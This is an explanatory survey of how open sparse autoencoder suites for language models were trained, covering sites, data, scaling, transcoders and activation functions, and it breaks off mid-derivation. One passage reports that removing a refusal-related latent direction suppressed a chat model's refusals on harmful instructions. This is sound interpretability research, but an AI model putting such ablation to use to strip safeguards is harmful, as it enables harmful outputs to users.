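# Training recipes of open sparse autoencoder suites: Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and their successors

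## What the open suites contain

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a simple neural network trained on the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model. It takes an activation, a vector of a few thousand numbers that mean little individually, and rebuilds it as a weighted sum of a few directions from a set of tens of thousands or more. Many of those directions track something a person can name. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, describes one that tracks Chinese text. When the team's model switched to Chinese partway through an English answer, suppressing that direction kept the answer in English.

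An SAE suite is a set of sparse autoencoders trained systematically across a model, ideally at every layer. Google DeepMind released the first large open suite, Gemma Scope, in August 2024, and a group at Fudan University followed with Llama Scope in October. Both teams published accounts of their training, so their choices can be compared. Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) and Qwen-Scope (2026) show which of those choices later builders kept.

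### Activations inside a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. The models here are transformers, which are built as a stack of layers. Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, Gemma 2 9B has 42 and Llama 3.1 8B has 32. The number before the "B" gives the approximate parameter count in billions. For each token, the model carries a vector called the residual stream from the bottom of the stack to the top. In Llama 3.1 8B, this vector has 4,096 entries.

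Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then processes each token's vector separately, through a wide row of simple units called neurons. Neither one overwrites the residual stream. Each takes it as input and adds an output to it, so that, leaving normalisation steps aside,

$$h' = h + \text{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \text{MLP}(h').$$

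Later layers receive the outputs of earlier ones only through the residual stream, the running sum to which each layer adds its outputs. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) calls this stream a bottleneck and notes that a single sublayer's output is typically a small fraction of the total. Researchers can inspect a layer at three obvious sites: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the layer has added both.

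### From neurons to dictionaries

Single neurons proved to be poor units of interpretation because many are polysemantic, meaning that they fire in contexts with nothing evident in common. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) breaks down into four assumptions: an activation vector is a combination of independent features; each feature is a direction, and the distance along it gives the feature's strength; only a few features are present at a time; and there are more features than the vector has dimensions. A network that stores features this way cannot give each one its own neuron, so most neurons take part in several.

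A 4,096-dimensional space can hold only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions, but it can hold far more that are nearly perpendicular. When He and colleagues drew 32,768 random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the most similar pair had a cosine similarity of 0.09, on a scale where 0 is perpendicular and 1 is identical. With 131,072 directions, the figure rose to 0.10. Features that overlap this little interfere little, as long as few are active at once. The hypothesis remains a working assumption, because researchers have found some features that lie on circles rather than along single directions. He and colleagues acknowledge counterexamples but still use the framework.

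An SAE is an attempt to undo superposition. Given an activation $x$ with $n$ entries, it computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first equation, the encoder, turns the $n$ entries of $x$ into $M$ numbers, with $M$ much larger than $n$, and the activation function $\sigma$ sets nearly all of them to zero. The second, the decoder, adds up the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, each weighted by the matching entry of $f(x)$, to produce a reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

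Each of the $M$ hidden units is called a latent. Its row of $W_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder direction, which determines what makes it fire. Its column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction, which is added to the reconstruction in proportion to how strongly the latent fires. The decoder directions together form the dictionary, $M$ is the SAE's width, and $M/n$ is the expansion factor. The Gemma Scope paper reserves "feature" for the concepts that the language model is thought to represent, since a learned latent may not match one of them. Many other papers, including Llama Scope, use "feature" for both latents and concepts.

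These networks are shallow but large. A dictionary of 131,072 latents for a 4,096-entry vector needs two matrices of about 537 million weights each. Together they have about 1.07 billion weights for one site in one layer, while the whole model has 8 billion.

### The original recipe and its shrinkage problem

Reconstruction error alone gives training no reason to prefer a sparse answer, so the loss needs a second term. What researchers want to penalise is the number of active latents. But a count is flat almost everywhere and jumps when a latent switches on or off, which leaves ordinary gradient descent nothing to follow. The first SAEs for language models got around this with the ReLU activation function, $\sigma(z) = \max(0, z)$, and an L1 penalty, which adds up the sizes of the latents instead of counting them:

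$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} |f_i(x)|.$$

The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate. A higher value buys a sparser code at the price of a worse reconstruction.

The trouble is that the penalty falls on strength as well as on number. Suppose that an activation consists of a single feature, $x = c\,d$, where $d$ has unit length and one latent already has exactly $d$ as its decoder direction. The right value for that latent is $f = c$. With the biases at zero, the loss is

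$$(c - f)^2 + \lambda f,$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives $f = c - \lambda/2$. If $c$ is below $\lambda/2$, the best value is zero, which is the sparsity the penalty is there to produce. But a latent that does belong in the reconstruction also comes out too small, by the same $\lambda/2$. With $c = 3$ and $\lambda = 1$, the SAE settles on 2.5. This is shrinkage. The arithmetic gets messier when several overlapping latents fire together, but the downward pull on their values remains, and it grows as researchers raise $\lambda$ in search of a sparser code.

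The L1 penalty can also be reduced without making the latents any sparser. Halving every latent and doubling every decoder column halves the penalty but leaves $\hat{x}$ unchanged. One standard remedy is to rescale the columns to unit length after each training step.

Newer designs avoid shrinkage by leaving the size of active latents out of the sparsity term. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest latents, and JumpReLU keeps those above a learned threshold. Lieberum and colleagues note that both methods more cleanly separate which latents are active from how strongly they activate. He and colleagues found that, in the residual stream at three depths of Llama 3.1 8B, TopK SAEs with about 50 active latents matched or beat ReLU and L1 SAEs with around 150. They attributed this partly to reduced shrinkage and partly to the removal of weak activations, but did not test the two causes separately.

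### L0, delta loss and FVU

That comparison relies on a measure of sparsity called L0, the number of latents active on a token, usually averaged over many tokens. An L0 of 50 in a dictionary of 32,768 latents means that about 0.15% of them are active at a time. A lower L0 is better as long as the reconstruction stays accurate, which researchers commonly check in two ways.

The more direct check is delta loss, which measures how much the language model's next-token prediction loss on ordinary text rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the true activation at one site. Llama Scope reports a rise of 0.162 for one of its wider SAEs, in the residual stream of layer 15. If the loss is in natural-log units, as is usual, the replacement lowers the probability the model gives the correct next token by about 15% on (geometric) average.

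The other check never runs the rest of the model. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the SAE's squared error with that of a trivial guess, the mean activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|_2^2}.$$

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one no better than the mean. FVU takes little compute to calculate, but it weighs every error by its size, whether or not the language model's output depends on it. Gemma Scope therefore uses delta loss as its primary measure of fidelity and FVU as a secondary one.

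Some papers instead report explained variance, which should equal 1 minus the FVU. *Llama Scope*, however, divides the error by $\|x\|_2^2$, the squared length of the activation, without first subtracting the mean. Averaged over a dataset, this denominator exceeds the FVU's by $\|\bar{x}\|_2^2$, so the same reconstruction gets a higher explained variance in *Llama Scope* when the mean activation is far from zero.

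### Why a whole suite mattered in 2024

By mid-2024, the largest SAEs were Anthropic's, with up to 34 million latents, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI's, with up to 16 million, trained on GPT-4. *Llama Scope* notes that each company covered the residual stream at a single layer, the middle one in Claude and one about five-sixths of the way up in GPT-4. Both models were also proprietary, so outsiders could not get the activations they would need to use the SAEs.

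A dictionary for a single layer is enough to list the concepts present at that depth, but finding out how the model computes them takes dictionaries all along the path. This work, called circuit analysis, traces how latents at one site drive latents at another. Researchers had done it on small models, where they could afford to train all the dictionaries themselves. Gemma Scope gives circuit analysis as the main reason for covering every layer and sublayer of Gemma 2 despite the cost. Llama Scope adds that some questions need more than one width at the same site, such as whether a broad latent in a small dictionary splits into narrower ones in a larger dictionary.

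### The releases

Gemma Scope contains more than 400 SAEs. Most of them cover every layer of two models, with three sites per layer and two widths per site. This makes 156 SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, and 252 for Gemma 2 9B, which has 42. The rest include SAEs in a range of widths at one middle layer of each model, six SAEs with about a million latents each, and three SAEs for the larger Gemma 2 27B. Nearly all the SAEs were trained on activations from base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained as assistants. Six were trained on the instruction-tuned version of the 9B model.

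The team released several SAEs of differing sparsity for each combination of model, layer, site and width, over 2,000 in total. Counting one SAE per combination gives more than 30 million latents. These do not all represent distinct concepts, since neighbouring layers carry much of the same information, and Lieberum and colleagues expect many latents to overlap.

The landing page for Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* lists nine repositories of weights, one for each combination of model and site. Folder names in each repository give the layer, width and measured L0. The public demonstration on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, uses a 16K-wide SAE with an average L0 of 71, from layer 20 of the 2B model.

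Llama Scope is more uniform. It covers all 32 layers of one base model, Llama 3.1 8B, with four training positions per layer and two widths, for a total of 256 networks and roughly 21 million latents. The first three positions are the same sites as in Gemma Scope, apart from details of exactly where the activations are taken. The fourth is a transcoder, a sparse network of the same shape as an SAE that takes the MLP's input and predicts its output. A transcoder approximates the MLP's computation, which is useful for tracing circuits, whereas an SAE on the MLP output describes only the result. Gemma Scope also has transcoders, but only for the 2B model. Each position and width comes at one sparsity setting, so a user who wants a sparser or denser version has to train it.

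Both suites are free to use and adapt. Gemma Scope has a CC-BY-4.0 licence, although the Gemma 2 models have a custom one. OpenMOSS, the Fudan group, hosts Llama Scope's weights in its *Llama-Scope* repository, which has an Apache 2.0 licence.

The later releases differ more from one another. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, in both base and instruction-tuned versions. It provides SAEs and transcoders at every layer, with Matryoshka training (nested parts of a dictionary must each reconstruct the activation), and adds networks that span several layers. *Qwen-Scope* covers seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models but has SAEs only for the residual stream. Two of the seven are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters on each token. The suite contains 544 SAEs in 14 groups, each with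 one SAE per layer.

In January 2025 the interpretability company Goodfire published one SAE for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and one for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B, with L0 values of 91 and 121. Its announcement, *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, does not give their widths or the number of training tokens. In June 2026 a separate Alibaba group described JumpReLU SAEs trained on public text for three instruction-tuned Qwen3 models in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The group promised to release the weights in the following months.

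The table compares the four suites with full reports. In it, K means 1,024 and M means 1,024 × 1,024. The "131K" dictionaries in the Gemma Scope report and the "128K" ones in Llama Scope have the same width (131,072). Token counts are per SAE.

| Suite | Models | Sites | Widths | Activation function | Sparsity setting | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, all layers; 27B and 9B instruction-tuned, three layers each | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output; transcoders on 2B | All layers: 16K and 64K (2B), 16K and 128K (9B); selected layers: up to 1M | JumpReLU | Several penalty coefficients, hence several L0 values | 4 billion (16K), 16 billion (1M), 8 billion (all others) |
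| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B, all layers | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output; transcoders | 32K and 128K | TopK in training, JumpReLU in use | K = 50 | Not stated |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B, all layers, base and instruction-tuned | Residual stream, attention output, MLP output; transcoders; multi-layer networks | All layers: 16K and 256K; four layers: up to 1M | JumpReLU | Target L0 of 10 or 100; on four layers 10, 50 or 150 | Not stated |
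| Qwen-Scope | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B, all layers | Residual stream | 32K to 128K | TopK | K = 50 or 100 | Not stated |

The last column is the least well documented. McDougall and colleagues write that they largely kept the method of the first Gemma Scope, and they discuss only what changed. Its 4 to 16 billion tokens may therefore still apply, but they don't confirm this, and the standard widths are different. Llama Scope names its training text, the public SlimPajama collection, but doesn't give the amount. The Qwen Team used in-house pretraining text, which outsiders could not reproduce even with a token count.

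Smaller omissions also matter. The Qwen Team discarded activations with extremely large norms to keep training stable, but did not publish the cut-off. A fair test of their SAEs should apply the same filter, so *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has to guess the cut-off. It tries 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm when measuring how well six of the SAEs reconstruct Qwen3 8B's activations.

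## Choosing which activations to train on

An SAE can learn only what its training activations contain, so a recipe begins with choosing where in the language model to read activations, what text to run through the model and which tokens to leave out.

### Layers and sites

Both 2024 teams covered every layer to support circuit analysis, which is also a reason to train at several sites within each layer. Suppose a concept is missing from the residual stream after layer 10 but present after layer 11. Residual-stream dictionaries at those two layers will show the change, but not whether attention or the MLP caused it. Dictionaries trained on the outputs of layer 11's attention and MLP can show which one did. Each additional site requires generating and storing another full set of activations.

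Gemma Scope and Llama Scope read the residual stream at the same point but read attention at different points. In an attention sublayer, several heads each produce a short vector, and a matrix called $W_O$ mixes these into one vector of the residual stream's size. Gemma Scope joins the heads' vectors end to end, before $W_O$, and trains one SAE on the result. Each decoder direction therefore has a separate block of entries for each head, so a user can see which heads a latent draws on. But these directions are not in the residual stream's coordinates. To compare one with a residual-stream latent, a user has to pass it through $W_O$ and allow for a normalisation step that follows it in Gemma 2. Llama Scope trains on the attention layer's output, which needs no such conversion.

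Gemma 2 also normalises each MLP output before adding it to the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues collect the MLP outputs after this normalisation, so the SAE is trained to reconstruct the same vector that the MLP layer adds to the stream.

The teams disagree about which site gives the best results. In Gemma Scope, residual-stream SAEs raised the language model's loss more than attention or MLP SAEs did, although the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was roughly the same at all three sites. McDougall and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 3. The reason may be that a sublayer's output is a small part of the stream, so even a large error there is a small error in what later layers receive. Llama Scope reports that its residual-stream SAEs generally explained more variance and raised the loss less than its other SAEs. It suggests cross-layer superposition as the cause, meaning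 that several layers write a feature jointly and any one layer's output contains only a weak part of it. The suites differ in model, activation function and width, and neither team tested its explanation.

The Qwen Team gives no explicit reason for reading only the residual stream, although the choice suits the uses described in *Qwen-Scope*. The team steers a model by changing its residual stream $h$ to

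$$h' = h + \alpha d,$$

where $d$ is a latent's decoder direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. It uses the same operation to make a model repeat itself on purpose, which supplies bad examples for reinforcement learning. None of its applications traces a circuit. Three sites per layer would also have tripled the number of SAEs.

### Transcoders and skip connections

An SAE on the MLP output is awkward for circuit analysis because tracing one of its latents back to the MLP's input means going through the MLP's nonlinear neurons, whose response to one change depends on the rest of the input. A transcoder replaces the whole MLP in the analysis. McDougall and colleagues explain that if a researcher holds the attention patterns fixed, the direct connection from one transcoder latent to a later one is linear. The researcher can then calculate how much each earlier latent contributed to the later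 one.

Lieberum and colleagues trained their transcoders for Gemma 2 2B almost exactly as they trained the MLP SAEs. The two differences are that they did not initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder or subtract the decoder bias from the input, because a transcoder's input and output are different kinds of vector.

The results were disappointing. At equal L0, the transcoders raised the language model's loss more than the MLP SAEs did. Jacob Dunefsky, Philippe Chlenski and Neel Nanda had reported the opposite earlier in 2024 for GPT-2 Small, a much smaller and older model. Lieberum and colleagues offer four possible reasons for the reversal:

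- Transcoders may cope less well than SAEs with larger models or newer designs. Gemma 2 has gated MLPs, in which one set of values scales another, and GPT-2 Small does not.
- JumpReLU may help SAEs more than it helps transcoders.
- One of the two teams may have made a mistake in its code.
- Other training details may favour SAEs. The GPT-2 work used a low learning rate and had no method for preventing or reviving dead latents, so its SAEs may have been weak competitors.

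They did not test any of these. The Gemma result is the less surprising of the two because a transcoder has a harder task than an MLP SAE. It has to compute the MLP's output from the MLP's input, whereas the SAE receives that output and only has to compress it. A somewhat higher loss may also be acceptable in exchange for linear connections, and comparing losses cannot show whether it is.

For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues kept transcoders and offered a version with one more term:

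$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x.$$

Here $x$ is the MLP's input, $\hat{y}$ is the prediction of its output, and $W_{\text{skip}}$ is a learned matrix that bypasses the latents. The matrix is meant to handle the part of the MLP's computation that is close to linear. An ordinary transcoder has to use latents to imitate that part, while a skip transcoder can use its latents for the rest. The team also hoped that when several layers share a feature, the matrix could carry it through a layer without a new latent.

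For vectors of 4,096 entries, the extra matrix has about 17 million weights, less than 2% of the number in a dictionary of 131,072 latents. McDougall and colleagues found that adding it lowered FVU at a given L0. In a circuit traced on one prompt in the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 1B, it also reduced the number of latents needed to account for the same share of the influence on the output. They compared transcoders with and without the skip, so the gap between transcoders and MLP SAEs remains an open question. The skip also makes part of the computation harder to interpret, because $W_{\text{skip}}$ is a dense linear map with no latents for a person to name.

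The multi-layer networks in Gemma Scope 2 target the same shared features. Its crosscoders cover four layers, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the model's depth. Each latent reads from one of these layers and can write to that layer and later ones, so later activations never help explain earlier ones. Cross-layer transcoders cover all the MLPs at once. Their parameter count grows with the square of the number of layers, so the team trained them only for the 270M and 1B models.

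### What text to run through the model

Sparse autoencoders are usually trained on activations from text similar to the language model's own training data. For its Gemma 2 autoencoders, Gemma Scope used text from the pretraining distribution of the previous generation, Gemma 1. Gemma Scope 2 used the pretraining distribution of Gemma 3. Llama Scope sampled SlimPajama's web pages, code, books, scientific papers and forum answers in their original proportions and cut every document to 1,024 tokens. Of the three data sources, only SlimPajama is available to outsiders who want to repeat the training.

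Activations from the same document resemble each other, so both 2024 teams also shuffled them. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled in batches of about a million activations. They suspected that shuffling perfectly would help little but did not check.

The choice of training text affects SAEs even when the collection is broad. Lieberum and colleagues measured delta loss on different parts of the Pile, another public collection of mixed text. Their SAEs did best on a set of formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament in many languages. They attributed the poor result to the SAEs being trained on mostly English text. This is plausible, but the effect of language is hard to separate from other differences between the subsets.

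*Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that Goodfire tried several combinations of datasets on Llama 3 8B. The most effective features for chat applications came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations between people and various chatbots, and Goodfire built on that result for its open SAEs. It removed about 30% of the latents from its Llama 3.1 8B SAE and 3.5% from its Llama 3.3 70B SAE, including both dead and harmful latents. Most of the harmful ones concerned graphic descriptions of crime, which Goodfire traced to parts of the chat data.

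### Tokens left out

Language models use a few special tokens that are not text, such as markers for the beginning and end of a sequence and padding that fills out short sequences. Gemma Scope excluded the activations of all three from training. Llama Scope put a beginning marker before every document, to match the model's usual input format, but excluded the activations of the beginning and end markers from training.

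The beginning marker is the main problem. Nothing comes before it, so its activation is identical in every document and the SAE learns nothing from it after the first example. Its activation can also be enormous, and squared error magnifies the difference. An activation with 50 times the usual length has 2,500 times the usual squared length, which in a document of 1,024 tokens would be more than twice the total for all the other tokens.

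Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, applied an SAE trained on the base version of Mistral 7B to the chat version. About 0.2% of the chat model's activations had outlying norms, nearly all of them at beginning-of-sequence tokens and newlines. The SAE's mean squared error was 1,327 with these activations filtered out and 724,350 with them included. An SAE trained on the chat model itself handled the same outliers, so an SAE can learn to reconstruct them, but this ability does not transfer to a closely related model.

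A filter based on the names of special tokens misses the newlines. The Qwen Team avoids this problem by filtering on norms. The extreme activations that its filter removed were mostly in Qwen3 1.7B and 8B, especially at the first token of a sequence. With either filter, the SAE isn't trained on the excluded activations, so anyone who inserts its reconstructions into a running model should leave the original activations in place at those positions.

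### One scale for every layer

Even ordinary activations differ in length by orders of magnitude between layers and sites. This matters because Gemma Scope's loss adds a fixed penalty $\lambda$ for each active latent to the squared reconstruction error, so activating a latent lowers the loss only if it reduces that error by more than $\lambda$.

If activations have a typical length of 10 in one layer and 100 in another, a latent that accounts for 1% of the squared length removes 1 unit of squared error in the first layer (1% of $10^2$) and 100 in the second. With $\lambda = 5$, training would suppress the latent in the first layer and keep the one in the second, although both are equally important to their layers. Dividing the activations by 10 in the first layer and by 100 in the second gives both a typical length of 1. Each latent then removes 0.01, and any $\lambda$ below that keeps both.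 At $\lambda = 0.001$, one of the values that Lieberum and colleagues used, a latent in any rescaled layer has to account for at least 0.1% of the average squared length to outweigh its penalty. Without rescaling, the same threshold would require $\lambda = 0.1$ in the first layer and $\lambda = 10$ in the second.

Lieberum and colleagues divided all activations at a site by one constant $C$, chosen so that their mean squared length was 1. Using the same constant for every token preserves the relative differences in length between tokens. Special tokens have to be removed before calculating $C$ because their activations can be much longer than the rest. If one token in 1,024 had an activation 50 times the usual length, the mean squared length would be about 3.4 times the ordinary value, and ordinary activations would have a squared length of about 0.29 after scaling instead of 1.

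Llama Scope also used one constant per site, but set the mean length to $\sqrt{n}$, which is 64 for Llama 3.1 8B. Settings that depend on scale therefore cannot be reused directly between the two suites. For transcoders, Llama Scope scaled the input and output separately, while Gemma Scope divided both by the same number, so the size of its targets could still vary between layers.

Users never see any of this, because both teams built the scaling into the released weights. In Gemma Scope, the SAE in training also subtracted the decoder bias from its input:

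$$f = \text{JumpReLU}_{\theta}\!\left(W_{\text{enc}}\left(\frac{x}{C} - b_{\text{dec}}\right) + b_{\text{enc}}\right),$$

where $\theta$ holds the thresholds. Multiplying everything inside the brackets by $C$, and the thresholds too, leaves the same latents active and makes each of them $C$ times as large. The released SAE therefore keeps both weight matrices and changes only the rest:

$$b'_{\text{enc}} = C\,(b_{\text{enc}} - W_{\text{enc}}b_{\text{dec}}), \qquad b'_{\text{dec}} = C\,b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \theta' = C\,\theta.$$

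It accepts raw activations and returns reconstructions at their original scale.

### Using base-model SAEs on chat models

Most people use instruction-tuned models, but most of the 2024 SAEs were trained on activations from base models. Training a second suite would roughly double the compute, so Gemma Scope and Llama Scope both tested whether their base-model SAEs also worked on instruction-tuned models.

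Lieberum and colleagues generated 1,024 responses with the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B and reconstructed the activations with two kinds of residual-stream SAE, one trained on the base model and one on the instruction-tuned model. The base-model SAEs raised the loss almost as little as the instruction-tuned ones did, but the gap in fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was wider. The team guesses that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features and adds some chat-specific features that have little effect on the next token, so missing those would hurt the reconstruction more than the loss. Rescaling the chat activations to the base model's average norm did not help.

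Neither set of SAEs in this comparison was trained on real conversations. The SAEs for the instruction-tuned model used the same pretraining documents as the base SAEs, with chat formatting wrapped around each one. The near tie between the two sets suggests that the choice of model to take activations from matters little, but it doesn't show whether training on real conversations would make a difference.

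Kissane and colleagues found a similar result with Mistral. With outliers removed, the base SAE raised the chat model's loss by 0.10 on the Pile, compared with 0.08 for an SAE trained on the chat model, though the base SAE used more latents (an L0 of 126 against 101). On the chat model's own responses, the increases were 0.33 and 0.30, so the two SAEs were still close, but both did far worse than on the Pile, the text they were trained on. The base SAE did not transfer at all for the first-generation Gemma 2B, where fine-tuning had changed the weights unusually much.

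Llama Scope tested all 64 of its residual-stream SAEs on activations from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using 4,000 chat histories. Only the two SAEs at the last layer did clearly worse than on the base model. At the same L0, the wider SAE at layer 15 raised loss by 0.090 on the instruction-tuned model, compared with 0.162 on the base model.

Delta loss depends on both the size of the SAE's errors and how much those errors worsen the model's predictions. Both the model and the text changed in this comparison, so the lower delta loss doesn't show that the SAE fits the instruction-tuned model better. He et al. read it as a sign that the chat task is less sensitive to errors. A fairer test would compare this SAE with one trained on the instruction-tuned model, evaluating both on the same chats, as Lieberum et al. did for Gemma.

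Loss is even less reliable when measured on user prompts. Lieberum and colleagues found that inserting a base SAE sometimes lowered the loss on them. Fine-tuning teaches a chat model to write responses, not to predict what users will type, so disturbing its activations can accidentally improve its predictions of user text.

### Longer documents

The 1,024-token limit in Llama Scope also raises the question of how well the SAEs work on longer texts. "Llama Scope" tests this on 166 documents from a long-text benchmark, each cut to 8,192 tokens. Over the last 1,024 tokens, the squared error was 12% higher than on the training data, and L0 had risen from 50 to 55. L0 can rise because the released SAEs use a threshold instead of a fixed number of active features. The error had levelled off by the end of the 8,192 tokens.

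The decline is mild for documents eight times as long as those in training. Some of it may come from the kind of document rather than its length, since the benchmark's texts are not a sample of SlimPajama. Llama 3.1 also accepts contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, far beyond the tested range.

An SAE's error also depends on token position within short documents. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that the error rose steeply from near zero over the first few tokens. It was almost flat after about 100 tokens for attention SAEs and levelled off more slowly for residual stream SAEs. For MLP SAEs, it peaked around the tenth token and then fell slightly. They suggest that attention does more as context accumulates, while much of the MLP's computation involves short runs of neighbouring words. Averaging the error over very short texts would therefore make an SAE look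 more accurate than it is on longer ones.

### Dependence on the training text

Transfer tests mostly keep the SAE's training text the same and change the language model. In a follow-up, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane's group did the reverse. They trained two SAEs on the middle layer of one small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, with the same width (32,768), the same settings and 400 million tokens each. One learned from the Pile, in chat formatting, and the other from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Each did better on its own kind of text:

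| Training text | Test text | L0 | Delta loss | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 57 | 0.390 | 81.2% |
| The Pile | LMSYS-Chat-1M | 75 | 0.502 | 75.4% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | The Pile | 71 | 0.616 | 74.2% |
| The Pile | The Pile | 63 | 0.280 | 80.8% |

These differences are moderate, but the gap was much larger for refusal, a concept that matters for safety. Earlier research had found that chat models represent refusal largely as a single direction in the residual stream. Researchers can calculate this direction by subtracting the average activation at the end of harmless requests from the average at the end of harmful ones. A good SAE should be able to reconstruct it from a few latents. A single latent from the chat-trained SAE approximated the direction better than 32 latents from the Pile-trained SAE.

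The chat-trained SAE had a latent that fired at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The closest match in the Pile-trained SAE seemed to track harmful subjects in general and fired on words such as "bomb". On 100 harmful instructions, removing the chat-trained latent's direction from the model suppressed refusals more than removing the Pile-trained latent's direction, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction itself.

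The group then trained two more SAEs on the base version of the model. The base-model SAE trained on chats recovered the refusal direction better than the chat-model SAE trained on the Pile, so the choice of training text mattered more than the choice of model for recovering this direction.

Their explanation is that an SAE with some 32,000 latents gains little by using one for something rare in its training text, and the Pile has plenty of violent subject matter but few harmful requests addressed to an assistant. If that is right, a much wider SAE might find the refusal latent even in general text, and the group proposed testing this on Gemma Scope's wider dictionaries. The evidence is limited to one model of half a billion parameters, one SAE for each combination of model and text, and the older ReLU design with an L1 penalty. But it agrees with Goodfire's experience on a model 16 times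 as large. It also shows how a base suite can pass a transfer test on average loss and still lack a latent that a safety researcher needs.

For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues initialized each instruction-tuned model's SAE with the weights of the corresponding base model's SAE, then trained it on the instruction-tuned model's activations on chats. The prompts came from two public conversation datasets, LMSYS-Chat-1M and OpenAssistant. Gemma 3 wrote the responses, so the SAEs learned from the model's own answers rather than those of the various chatbots in LMSYS-Chat-1M.

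Starting from the base SAE saves a lot of training. Kissane and colleagues adapted their Mistral SAE with 5 million tokens, while training one from scratch took 800 million. The adapted SAE raised the chat model's loss by 0.11, compared with 0.08 for the one trained from scratch, but it had a lower L0 and needed no outlier filtering. McDougall and colleagues add that a shared starting point lets researchers compare the base and chat dictionaries directly, which helps in studying what fine-tuning changed.

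Other teams have not settled on one policy. The Qwen Team trained SAEs on an instruction-tuned model only for Qwen3.5 27B, and states in the model card *SAE Res Qwen3.5 9B Base W64K L0 50* that base-model SAEs are reasonable for studying fine-tuned versions in most situations. The Fudan group's tests favoured reusing base-model SAEs, but the group still trained separate ones for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model built on Llama 3.1 8B, and released them as OpenMOSS's *Llama Scope R1*.

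## Choosing between JumpReLU and TopK

An SAE's activation function determines which latents fire on each token. Google DeepMind trained its suites with JumpReLU, while the Fudan group and the Qwen Team used TopK. The two functions differ in how developers set the number of active latents and in whether that number can vary from token to token.

### A threshold for each latent

JumpReLU acts on a latent's pre-activation $z_i$, which is the encoder's output before the activation function:

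$$\text{JumpReLU}_{\theta_i}(z_i) = \begin{cases} z_i & \text{if } z_i > \theta_i, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Each latent has its own threshold $\theta_i$, a positive number that changes during training like any other parameter.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*. They explain the benefit with a latent whose pre-activation is high when its concept is present and low, but not always negative, when the concept is absent. Suppose the pre-activation is 2 when the concept is present and at most 0.5 when it is absent. A ReLU passes every positive value, so the latent often fires weakly when the concept is absent. Lowering the encoder bias by 0.5 stops these false firings but also reduces the correct value of 2 to 1.5. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 stops them without changing the 2.

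The loss charges a fixed price $\lambda$ for each active latent, however strongly it fires:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} H(z_i - \theta_i).$$

The step function $H$ is 1 for positive inputs and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the token's L0.

The one-feature example from the discussion of shrinkage shows which threshold minimizes this loss. Suppose the activation is $x = c\,d$, and one latent has decoder direction $d$ and pre-activation $c$. If the latent fires, the reconstruction is perfect and the loss is $\lambda$. If it doesn't fire, the loss is $c^2$. The best threshold is therefore $\sqrt{\lambda}$, and a latent above it keeps its full value. With $\lambda = 0.001$ and activations scaled to a typical length of 1, as in Gemma Scope, that threshold is about 0.032.

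### Why the threshold gets no ordinary gradient

Gradient descent adjusts each parameter according to how the loss responds to a small change in it. Suppose a latent's threshold moves from 0.0320 to 0.0321. A token with a pre-activation of 0.05 activates the latent by the same amount before and after the move, and a token with a pre-activation of 0.01 doesn't activate it either time. The loss jumps on a token whose pre-activation lies between the two thresholds and stays the same on all others. The derivative of a single token's loss with respect to the threshold is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump.

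The average loss over a large body of text behaves better. Some tokens do have pre-activations between 0.0320 and 0.0321, and their number grows smoothly with the width of the gap. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive the resulting slope:

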